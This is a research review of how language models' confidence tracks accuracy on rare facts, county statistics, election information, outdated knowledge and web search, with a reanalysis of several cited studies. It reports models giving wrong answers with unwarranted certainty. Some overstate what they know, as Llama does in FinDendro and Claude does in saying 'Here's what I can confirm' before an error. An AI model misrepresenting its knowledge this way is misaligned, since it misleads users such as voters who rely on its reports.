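### Does confidence fall as fast as accuracy?

A model can be less accurate on rare facts and still be well calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount. Whether researchers find that this happens depends on how they measure confidence.

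Token probabilities partly reflect rarity. *TailNLG* (2026) found that perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a model, was higher for obscure entities than for well-known ones. This shows that rare names are less predictable to the model, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence in answers about them is low enough.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, about the directors of films, the singers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Wrong answers had an average token probability of 0.765. Confidence rose only slightly with the popularity of the question's subject, once the researchers controlled for the popularity of the model's answer and how often the subject and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For films and songs, confidence rose more with how often the two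 appeared together.

This suggests one way a model can be confident about a rare fact it doesn't know. When asked who directed an obscure film, it may name a better-known director or the film's producer. About 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were better known than the right ones. A model might also name a county's sheriff when asked for its clerk, because the sheriff is in the news more often.

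*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), a multiple-choice study, found an even larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy fell from 45% when models chose little-known options to 3% when they chose very popular ones, while average confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. The study grouped answers by how well known the chosen option was, so it did not measure the effect of asking about rarer facts.

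Stated confidence may respond to rarity even less. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend Amazon products and checked whether the products were in the catalogue. Between the most and least popular groups of target products, the share of recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for a Claude model, while average stated confidence hardly changed. Recommending products is a different task from answering factual questions, but this is the most direct comparison of how accuracy and stated confidence change with rarity.

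On PopQA, stated confidence was also further from accuracy than token probability was. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.59 for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 0.71 for reasoning models, compared with 0.41 and 0.30 for a measure based on the probability of the whole answer. Calibration was poor on this test, which has many rare facts, but these averages don't measure how calibration changes as facts get rarer.

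Other studies show that stated confidence can still help in choosing which answers to trust. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini had an error rate of 32.3% on the 56% of PopQA questions where it stated the highest confidence, compared with 53.3% when it answered nearly every question. Even on these high-confidence answers its ECE was 0.202, so the stated percentages were much less useful for estimating how often the answers were right.

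Münch and colleagues found that some models can also judge how obscure a subject is. They compared models' ratings of their own knowledge of 3,884 real species with the number of Google results for each name. The correlation was 0.704 for GPT-4 and 0.362 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, while GPT-4 did so for 111. Across the models, higher confidence was associated with higher accuracy.

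These results suggest that confidence often falls as facts get rarer, but by less than accuracy does. That would fit the hard-easy effect in LifeEval and Mistral-7B's poorer calibration on the birth dates of less well-known people. But the evidence comes from different tasks and measures of confidence, and mostly from small or older models.

None of these studies measured how stated confidence changes with the rarity of a fact in GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. AA-Omniscience does not record confidence. Sadi and colleagues recorded hedges but did not compare them across specialist and general questions, and they did not run a planned test of whether models repeated the same answers.

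It is also difficult to say exactly how rare a fact is for a commercial assistant, because developers generally do not disclose their training data. Researchers instead estimate frequency from Wikipedia, web searches or public collections of text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, cautions that these estimates may differ from the frequencies in any particular model's training data.

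## Facts about particular places

Most facts about a small town or county appear in few sources, so an assistant is likely to get many of them wrong. The largest direct test of this covers American counties and uses models from 2024 and 2025. More recent tests use the questions people ask before local and regional elections, when a wrong date or district can keep someone from voting.

### Questions about American counties

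*LocalBench* is a test of 14,782 questions about 526 counties. Gao and colleagues based 6,120 of the questions on census data and other official statistics, 4,000 on local Reddit forums and 4,662 on local news. The statistical questions cover 34 measures, such as the average commute and the number of public libraries, in 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties. Half ask for a figure, and the other half ask how one county compares with another.

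OpenAI's o3 model wrote the forum and news questions. One example of an acceptable question is which city program in Broomfield, Colorado, was in its contract phase in March 2024. A second model then rejected questions that were subjective, had more than one answer or could apply to any county. It checked the questions only against their sources, and forum users can be mistaken, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

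To protect privacy, the filter also rejected questions and answers that named individuals. *LocalBench* should therefore contain no questions like "Who is the clerk of Harlow County?" It mainly tests knowledge of a place's statistics, events and customs.

The paper lists 13 models, but two are search-enabled versions of others on the list. A numerical answer had to be within 2% of the official figure. For the other questions, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the official one, and its verdicts matched those of human markers in 96% of 200 cases. The table shows seven of the 13 results.

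| Model | Right, non-numerical | Right, numerical | Numerical questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |

The best scores, 56.8% on non-numerical questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, both came from models with search.

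The 2% rule partly explains the very low numerical scores. If 60% of a county's homeowners had a mortgage in 2022, a model would have to answer between 58.8% and 61.2%, so the previous year's figure of 62% would fail. This is fair in one respect, because each statistical question specifies a year. But a near miss scores the same as an invented number, so the scores show that models rarely know the exact figure, not how good their estimates are.

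The scores on non-numerical questions may be too high, because about a quarter of these questions seem to be comparisons between counties. If the answer is either "higher" or "lower", a model that guesses will get about half of them right.

The paper also overstates how much search helped Gemini. Its reported gain of 13.6 percentage points on non-numerical questions is the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Pro itself gained only 4.3 points from search. The reported 5.3-point gain on numerical questions appears to come from the same mismatch, since Pro scored 12.8% both with and without search. The GPT-4.1 figures compare the same model with and without search, which lowered its accuracy by 11.4 points on non-numerical questions and raised it by 9.3 points on numerical ones.

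Gao and colleagues suggest that the design of current models is poorly suited to local knowledge. Their evidence is that larger models in the Qwen3 family did little better than smaller ones. On non-numerical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.9%, the 30-billion model 28.0% and the 235-billion model 27.3%. But the models would also score low if the facts were too rare in the training data for any of them to learn, and the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

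### Guesses and stated confidence

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the same accuracy on numerical questions, but GPT-4.1 produced far more wrong figures because it never declined. Assuming that the published accuracy is a share of all questions, the results out of every 100 were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 33.6 | 60.2 | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0 | 94% |

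Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, GPT-4o would score −27 and GPT-4.1 −88. GPT-4o answered fewer questions than GPT-4.1 but got at least as many right, though most of the figures it gave were still wrong. The later models were all less cautious, answering at least 75% of the numerical questions, and none got more than 15.5% of them right.

Gao and colleagues also recorded how confident models said they were in their answers. They published only the correlation between stated confidence and correctness, and only for eight of the 13 entries and for non-numerical questions. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-4o, 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.29 for GPT-4.1, so these models were somewhat more confident when they were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model without search, had a correlation of −0.09, so it was, if anything, slightly more confident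 when it was wrong. With search, its correlation rose to 0.21.

Like AUROC, these correlations measure discrimination rather than calibration. The paper's conclusion lists confidence calibration among the models' failures, but readers would need average confidence as well as accuracy to check this. *LocalBench* gives good evidence that models attempt local questions they can't answer correctly, but almost none about how confident they say they are in those answers.

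### Elections in Scotland and Wales

Election tests fill one gap in *LocalBench* because many of their questions are about named people. They also test the services the public uses, often with search, instead of models under laboratory conditions.

For *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), the British think tank Demos tested five services before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, the AI Overviews in Google's search results, and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies, all on March 27 (Robinson, *A Scottish Post*, 2026). Of all the responses, 34.1% contained factual errors and 55.6% were entirely accurate.

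The share of responses with errors ranged from 9.0% for Grok to 56.4% for Replika, with Gemini at 21.8% and ChatGPT at 46.2%. With about 75 responses per service, chance could move a rate by up to 11 points in either direction, much less than the gap between ChatGPT and Grok. Replika, which few people would choose for election research, raises the overall rate. The average for the other three is 26%.

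Demos found several kinds of error. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*, the chatbots invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal. Robinson adds an outdated answer, which said that politicians were still under investigation when the investigation had already cleared them. The chatbots also told voters that they needed identification. This is true of British general elections but not of elections to the Scottish Parliament, so the chatbots may have applied a real rule to the wrong election.

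Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the same problem in several chatbots, which gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026.

Shortly before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok. Reporters posed as three fictional voters and asked whom to vote for, who was standing locally and how the voting system worked. Summer's report, *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, gives examples of misleading answers but no error rate.

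All six chatbots described the new voting system correctly, although it had never been used. They did worse on local details. Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency, ChatGPT and Meta AI named people who were not on the local lists, and many of the other lists left out candidates. Gemini's list for one constituency included Hefin David, a former member who had died in 2025. Three voters are too few to compare the chatbots, but the contrast suggests that recent information is easier to get right when it applies to a whole country and many sources explain it.

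### Elections in the United States

American tests suggest that assistants have become much better at basic election questions since early 2024. Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* reports that when the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson tested GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama 2 and Mistral at that time, half the responses were inaccurate. According to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, four of the five chatbots said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state had allowed election-day registration since 2019.

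States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found far fewer errors. In September and October 2025, researchers at the nonprofit asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries how to register to vote in six states and when the primary and general elections were. They collected 497 responses and found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they asked a wider range of questions for three of the states and found no errors in 402 responses.

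Part of this improvement may be due to changes in the test. The second round left out three states, and during it Google began to replace many of its written answers with only a list of links, which makes no claims that a marker could find wrong. Google did this in all 79 responses to an account with a history of reading sites that question election results. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its fall from 8.2% to zero is better evidence of progress.

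States United marked a list of candidates as accurate if everyone on it was running, even if others were missing. ChatGPT's lists were incomplete 88.9% of the time for governor, 35.7% for state attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United said that a voter who sees two names will think only those two people are running. Such an answer implies too much confidence, even though each name in it is correct.

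ChatGPT was more cautious when asked for the nearest polling place, referring the user to an official state election site in 88.2% of responses, compared with 33.6% for the other questions. It did not have the user's address, so any answer would have been a guess. The other questions had no such obvious gap, and an outdated list of candidates may be harder for a model to detect.

Tests closer to the November 2026 election found many more errors. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every American county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analyzed more than 3,000 of the results. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district in 48% of cases, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. Out of every 100 guides, about 41 named the right district and 11 named the wrong one.

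Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had the lowest error rates, but only because they usually named no district. GPT-4o's low error rate on county statistics also came more from declining to answer than from knowledge.

The errors had different causes. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small website that had the same mistake and labels much of its content as AI-generated. In Maryland, AI Mode gave the wrong district and added that Steny Hoyer was defending his seat there, although he had announced his retirement in January. ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Only the Missouri race looks like a fabrication, and it could be a real race from another year.

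The largest of the American tests, which Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, covered seven services, 63 close races for Congress and governor, and 151,872 answers to questions taken from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers to these questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

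Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports, among other errors, that Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones for Michigan's 4th congressional district. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Close races get more coverage than most, so chatbots may do worse on contests that few reporters follow.

ChatGPT's error rate was zero in February and about 10% in October, but the two studies used different questions and the later one also counted outdated statements, so the increase need not mean that ChatGPT got worse. Together with the test in Wales, the studies suggest that assistants have improved most on a small set of standard questions, such as how to register, and less on details that differ by district.

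The companies have started to supply some of this information directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now uses data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that works with election officials to track registration rules, deadlines and voting locations. Anthropic has a similar partnership. Schaul and Duncan point out that the voter guides still contained significant errors despite these arrangements, although many of those errors concerned districts and candidates, which OpenAI does not mention in its description of the data.

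### Errors that recur

Users can catch a wrong answer by asking again only if the error changes between attempts. A German test suggests that errors about local facts often stay the same.

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* is based on 598,717 responses to 817 prompts about the 2024 elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. The responses were collected over two months, with an average of more than 700 per prompt. Errors often seemed to be repeated, though AlgorithmWatch gives no figure for how often. Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time would not reveal repeated errors.

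Full Fact also found a handful of cases in which chatbots were clearly inconsistent when answering the same question on different days. A live service can change its answer because it finds a different web page or the company updates the model, so inconsistency over several weeks is not the same as low sampling agreement on one day.

The German error rates varied by model and by how the researchers accessed it. About 14% of GPT-4o's answers and 30% of GPT-3.5's were inaccurate. Gemini's rate was 45% before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony and 60% before the one in Brandenburg three weeks later. The researchers used developer interfaces to test these three models, but the public Gemini app blocked nearly all such questions. Microsoft's Copilot, which they tested as an ordinary chatbot, was blocking about 80% of questions by the end of the study. Between 5% and 10% of the answers it did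 give had clear errors.

The models made several mistakes because they lacked information about new or little-known subjects. They invented names for the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a party founded that year, and merged details of different people who shared a candidate's name. All four models are now outdated, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. But the merged biographies illustrate a lasting difficulty with local facts, because a little-known candidate may share a name with someone better known elsewhere.

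### Rural areas, other countries and other languages

*LocalBench* does not show whether models are less accurate about rural areas than about cities. Gao and colleagues labeled 3,793 questions as rural, 4,166 as suburban and 6,823 as urban, but did not report accuracy separately for each group. They cite earlier research in which models did better on well-documented regions, and caution that their own test still underrepresents rural counties with little online presence.

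Differences between American states are easier to find, though they may have more to do with the election than the place. In the States United test, lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in 100% of responses about Arizona, 77.8% about Michigan and 44.4% about Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still entering the race. Finn, Bell and colleagues found in *The 2026 Midterms* that AI tools tend to shift their answers about American politics to the national level, which would also leave out state-specific details.

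The German study is this section's main evidence on local elections outside the United States and Britain. Gao and colleagues mention other geographic tests, including tests of national statistics for more than 180 countries, cultural terms from New Zealand, and models' ability to adapt facts to Indian states and cities. These tests cover larger areas or different skills than a question about a county office does. The clearest geographic difference in calibration is the one between nationalities in Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates.

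The accuracy of AI answers about the same place can vary with the language of the question. The Latin Times reported that in the 2024 American election, more than half of AI answers to election questions in Spanish contained incorrect information, compared with 43% in English. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) repeated the comparison with 2,400 responses from six leading models about voting in ten states. The models again did worse in Spanish, and one of the researchers suggested that this was partly because fewer sources are available in Spanish.

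In the study of 63 races, services refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Spanish speakers may therefore get fewer answers as well as less accurate ones. Declining more often because good sources are scarcer would be sensible caution, but the published figures combine refusals with technical failures.

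### How certain the wrong answers sounded

Most of the election studies recorded whether answers were right, but few recorded how confident they sounded. States United warns voters not to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, but its researchers rated answers only on accuracy, completeness, content and sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) mentions misleading confidence in wrong answers to a broader set of news questions, but gives no measurement of it.

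Two studies come closer to measuring calibration. AlgorithmWatch observed that models did not always make clear when their information was out of date, and it describes their invented details about new parties and candidates as "overconfident extrapolation". That is a judgment about the content of the answers, and the summary does not report how many were hedged. Full Fact scores answers on five criteria. One of these, transparency, covers the communication of uncertainty, the use of sources and the separation of fact from opinion, so a low score could have several causes.

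In The Washington Post's voter guides, the chatbots typically noted that the information might be wrong or directed voters to an official site, often below hundreds of words of detailed answers. These warnings give readers a reason to check the guide, but because they appear on nearly every guide, right or wrong, readers can't use them to tell which guides are accurate.

Wording within the answer could be more informative, but it could also mislead. Gemini described its outdated Welsh list as people who might "usually" stand, which at least signaled that it was not the actual list. Claude introduced a wrong answer about Wyoming with "Here's what I can confirm" and named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate. They were on the Wyoming ballot for other offices, Meier for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

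## Recent facts and answers found by web search

Many of the election errors involved facts that had changed or were only weeks old. An assistant without web search can get a recent fact wrong for three reasons:

- The event happened after the model's training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in late 2025 can't have learned the result of a Harlow County referendum in March 2026.
- The fact changed after the cutoff. The model learned that Joan Petrie was the county clerk, and Carl Dunning then replaced her.
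- The event happened shortly before the cutoff, when people had written little about it. If the county closed a bridge in September 2025, the training data may contain only one notice about it, because the minutes and news reports came later.

The model can recall little or nothing about the referendum or the bridge, so its confidence should be low, and a date in the question can indicate that the event is recent. The question "Who is the county clerk?" includes no date, and the model can recall a well-supported answer that may be outdated.

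AI models have more trouble with facts that changed recently, even when the changes are well documented. Ahmed and colleagues asked 12 models about medical recommendations that the authorities had reversed. All 12 did very well on reversals from years before their training. On recent reversals, GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%, though those questions may also have been harder in other ways.

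### How justified confidence goes stale

Suppose that in late 2025 a model names Petrie with 95% confidence, and 95% of its answers at that confidence are right. Its confidence is justified because sixteen years of text support the answer. The model's parameters do not change after training, so it will still give 95% in 2027, when many such answers will no longer be true.

Elbadry and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance that a fact has changed since the cutoff:

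chance of change = 1 − e^(−ρ*t*)

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year and *t* is the number of years since the cutoff. A model that was rightly 95% confident at its cutoff should therefore lower its confidence to 95% × e^(−ρ*t*). The table applies this formula to two posts, using invented average terms.

| Post | Average term | At the cutoff | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
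| County clerk | 8 years | 95% | 84% | 74% |
| Football coach | 18 months | 95% | 49% | 25% |

The formula assumes that changes are equally likely at any time, but elected clerks mostly change after elections. Any such correction also requires rough estimates of the model's knowledge cutoff and today's date.

### What models claim to know

The most detailed test of whether models can identify where their knowledge ends comes from finance. Analysts test forecasting models on past months, but the results mean little if a model has already learned what happened. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a test of whether a model can identify which outcomes it has learned.

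FinDendro has 2,226 facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026. They include 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and unemployment, 540 share prices and 333 interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve. One version of each question asks only for the answer. For example, the options for inflation in June 2023 are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. Another version lists every option twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value".

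A model could get many of these questions right without remembering the answers. Repeating the previous month's figure gives the correct answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers left those out of the accuracy score. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which random guessing would score about 27%.

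| Model | Accuracy | Claimed to know | Accuracy when claiming to know | Accuracy when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Some models were underconfident and others were overconfident. GPT-5 answered that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then guessed correctly when it chose $55.51. On share-price questions overall, it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. The two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of all the facts but did little better than chance.

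The first two columns of the table are not directly comparable, however. Accuracy covers the 1,340 controlled facts, while the claims cover all 2,226. Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. The paper's results for different periods make it possible to work out how often four of the models claimed knowledge of the controlled facts alone. A rough correction for guessing, which treats each fact as either known or guessed at random, then gives a fairer comparison:

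| Model | Estimated share known | Claimed to know, same facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 45% | −22 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 36% | −1 point |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 29% | −3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 52% | +30 points |

On this estimate, GPT-5 still claims to know too few facts and Llama far too many, while the other two claim about the right number overall. But DeepSeek's claims are a poor guide to which facts it knows, because it was right about nearly half of those it said it didn't know. GPT-5 seems to apply a strict standard for saying "I know". Its claims are reliable, but its denials are much weaker evidence that its answer is wrong.

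Qian and colleagues also compared the date when each model's accuracy dropped with the date when its claims to know the facts dropped. For GPT-5, both fell after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. GPT-5 denied knowing any of the 231 controlled facts from later dates.

Llama has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, while its answers still indicated knowledge of facts up to the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. This gap stayed at six to seven quarters when the researchers changed the threshold for deciding when knowledge ends. GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six under the same change, so its result is less certain.

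Llama's training data runs to the end of 2023, but the model seems to have learned few of the monthly financial figures from the last two and a half years of that period. A user who trusted the stated cutoff would expect it to give those figures correctly, and the model's own claims also suggested, to some extent, that it could. The test covers only one country's financial data, and the model's knowledge of other subjects may end at different dates.

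### Does the model know today's date?

A model also needs today's date to judge how old its knowledge is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year a model treats as current, both by asking it directly and by inferring the year from verb tense. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" treats 1960 as the past. The first year for which "is" or "will" is a more likely continuation than "was" marks the start of the model's present.

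Across 13 base models, the year implied by the model's grammar was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The stated year was far less accurate before post-training. Two base models with data up to 2023 put the current year between 2011 and 2016, but both gave 2023 after training on sample answers.

When the researchers told models that it was a different year, the year the models stated changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses did so in only 1.7%. An assistant that correctly gives today's date may therefore still process other text as if it were the year its training data ended. The study tested verb tenses in small and older models, so it doesn't show that this causes stale answers.

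FinDendro produced a similar result. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a date just before each event, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

### A sign of change that confidence misses

A model's internal activity may indicate that an answer is out of date, even if the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect the passage of time. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who coaches a team or heads a government. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while answering, to predict whether each fact had changed since the model's cutoff.

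The probe could have relied on a shortcut, learning only that facts are more likely to have changed when the question mentions a later year. To limit this, the researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff and tested the probe on facts it had not seen in training. It distinguished changed from unchanged facts with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 across six models.

Measures of confidence and correctness did little better than chance at the same task. Semantic entropy scored 0.54 on average, and the best of the others scored 0.56. This shows that low confidence is a poor sign of out-of-date knowledge. When models named someone who had left the post before the cutoff, 31% of those answers were more certain than the median correct answer. The comparison doesn't test how well these methods find wrong answers, which is what they were designed to do.

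The probe may detect changes after the model's training by recognizing posts that change hands often. The researchers checked this with their formula for the chance of change, which uses only a post's history. On posts that had changed hands before the cutoff, the formula scored 0.71, better than every confidence measure but below the probe's 0.91 on the same questions.

The researchers also gave the same questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. When the holder of a post had changed between the two cutoffs, the earlier model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. This suggests that the signal depends on what each model learned. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so some of the difference could come from the probes.

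The signal could help an assistant decide when to search. In a simulation where the assistant could look up 20% of the questions, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% using the formula and 45% using the model's uncertainty about its first token. The probe did worse on facts with few dated mentions in a public collection of training text, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.95 for facts with the most. It would therefore probably be less useful for questions about a county clerk than about a head of government. All six models were small, and ordinary users of commercial assistants can't read the internal numbers a probe needs.

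### Confidence before and after the cutoff

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether models become more overconfident about events after their cutoff, using 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned each result into questions such as whether researchers would achieve it by a certain date and which of four methods would work. They also altered details of many results to create claims that the original papers did not support.

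On 500 of these events, overconfidence did not consistently increase after the cutoff. For the four-option questions, GPT-5.4's signed gap went from +0.3 points before its cutoff to −0.5 after, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from −5.1 to −0.8. DeepSeek R1 was already overconfident, and its gap widened from +24.6 to +33.2.

Accuracy did not fall much either. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time for results from before its cutoff and 53% for results from after it, both close to chance. The training data may have included few of these specialist papers, or asking for a prediction may have kept the models from using what they knew. Either way, the date of a specialist result was a poor guide to whether the model could answer correctly.

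All six models were overconfident on the yes-or-no questions when measured over the full set of events. GPT-5.4's average stated confidence was 70%, but it was right 50% of the time.

### Search moves the problem to the sources

An assistant that searches the web also has to notice when it has failed to find the right page.

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism of eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt, a Google search returned the original article within the first three results.

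Columbia Journalism Review reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 responses, so it gave at least 119 (89%) of its wrong answers without a hedge.

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT never declined to answer, while Copilot declined more often than it answered. In an earlier Tow Center test, ChatGPT acknowledged a problem in only seven of 153 wrong or partly wrong responses, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

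The task was unusual, since few people ask an assistant to identify an article from an excerpt. Some publishers also blocked the tools from reading their sites, which made failure more likely. Most of the tools seldom answered that they couldn't find the article, though a blocked page is a good reason to do so. The paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

A larger study later in 2025 used ordinary questions about the news and produced the 20% rate of major accuracy issues mentioned earlier. Journalists from 22 public-service media organizations in 18 countries rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters that coordinated the work with the BBC.

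The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. A link or a named newspaper suggests that someone has checked the claim, so a source that doesn't support the answer gives readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

The AI Track's *AI Assistants Misrepresent News in Nearly Half of Responses, Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT referred to Francis as the current pope months after his death. The papacy is one of the best-documented posts in the world, so a shortage of sources can't explain the mistake, but the large amount of old text naming Francis as pope could.

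News answers improved during 2025. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that 51% of answers to the BBC's questions had significant issues in the BBC's first study, compared with 37% in the second. Both studies are now old, and ChatGPT's answers to basic election questions had also improved by early 2026, so neither the 45% nor the Tow Center's 60% is a reliable estimate for today's assistants.

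### When the source is out of date

The medical test in which GPT-5.5 abandoned most of its correct answers after reading one outdated document was part of a larger study by Ahmed and colleagues. They collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules, including the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a forty-year-old precedent on how far courts should defer to government agencies.

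The results cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without a document. Given an outdated document and no instruction to trust it, a Llama model changed to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the models were instructed to follow the document. In the same kind of test, models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

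Search therefore helps a great deal when the page is current, but the models were not good at recognizing outdated pages. Real searches usually return several pages, and a newer one may correct an old one, so error rates are probably higher in tests with a single document than in everyday use. For a small county, though, the only page a search finds may be an old staff list that still names Petrie.

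For 50 of the reversals, the researchers showed models the same old document with the current date set either to when the advice was valid or to after its withdrawal. Changing the date changed the models' answers only a little. When the text also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in at least 47.

A county's staff list rarely includes a date when it will become outdated. A search engine can instead favor newer pages. The researchers tested a ranking method that did this, and it reduced errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the documents' dates were accurate.

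### Stated confidence with search on and off

Searching may also make a model more confident, whether or not it finds the right answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on two sets of factual questions. It compared the model's answers from memory, its answers with a search tool, and those of a version trained to search well. The last column shows the average confidence on questions that the model got wrong in all three settings.

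| Questions | Setting | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No search | 15.5% | 87.9% |
| | Search | 34.3% | 90.1% |
| | Search, with training | 43.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | No search | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| | Search | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| | Search, with training | 27.4% | 96.7% |

The model was more confident in its wrong answers when it could search. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to unreliable information in the search results. A tool that runs code made the model less confident in its wrong answers to mathematics questions, perhaps because code gives clear feedback when something fails.

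The researchers conclude that search makes calibration worse, but their measure covers only wrong answers. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points between the first and last settings, while confidence on the wrong answers rose by 7 points. The overall signed gap between confidence and accuracy therefore probably narrowed, though the model remained very overconfident.

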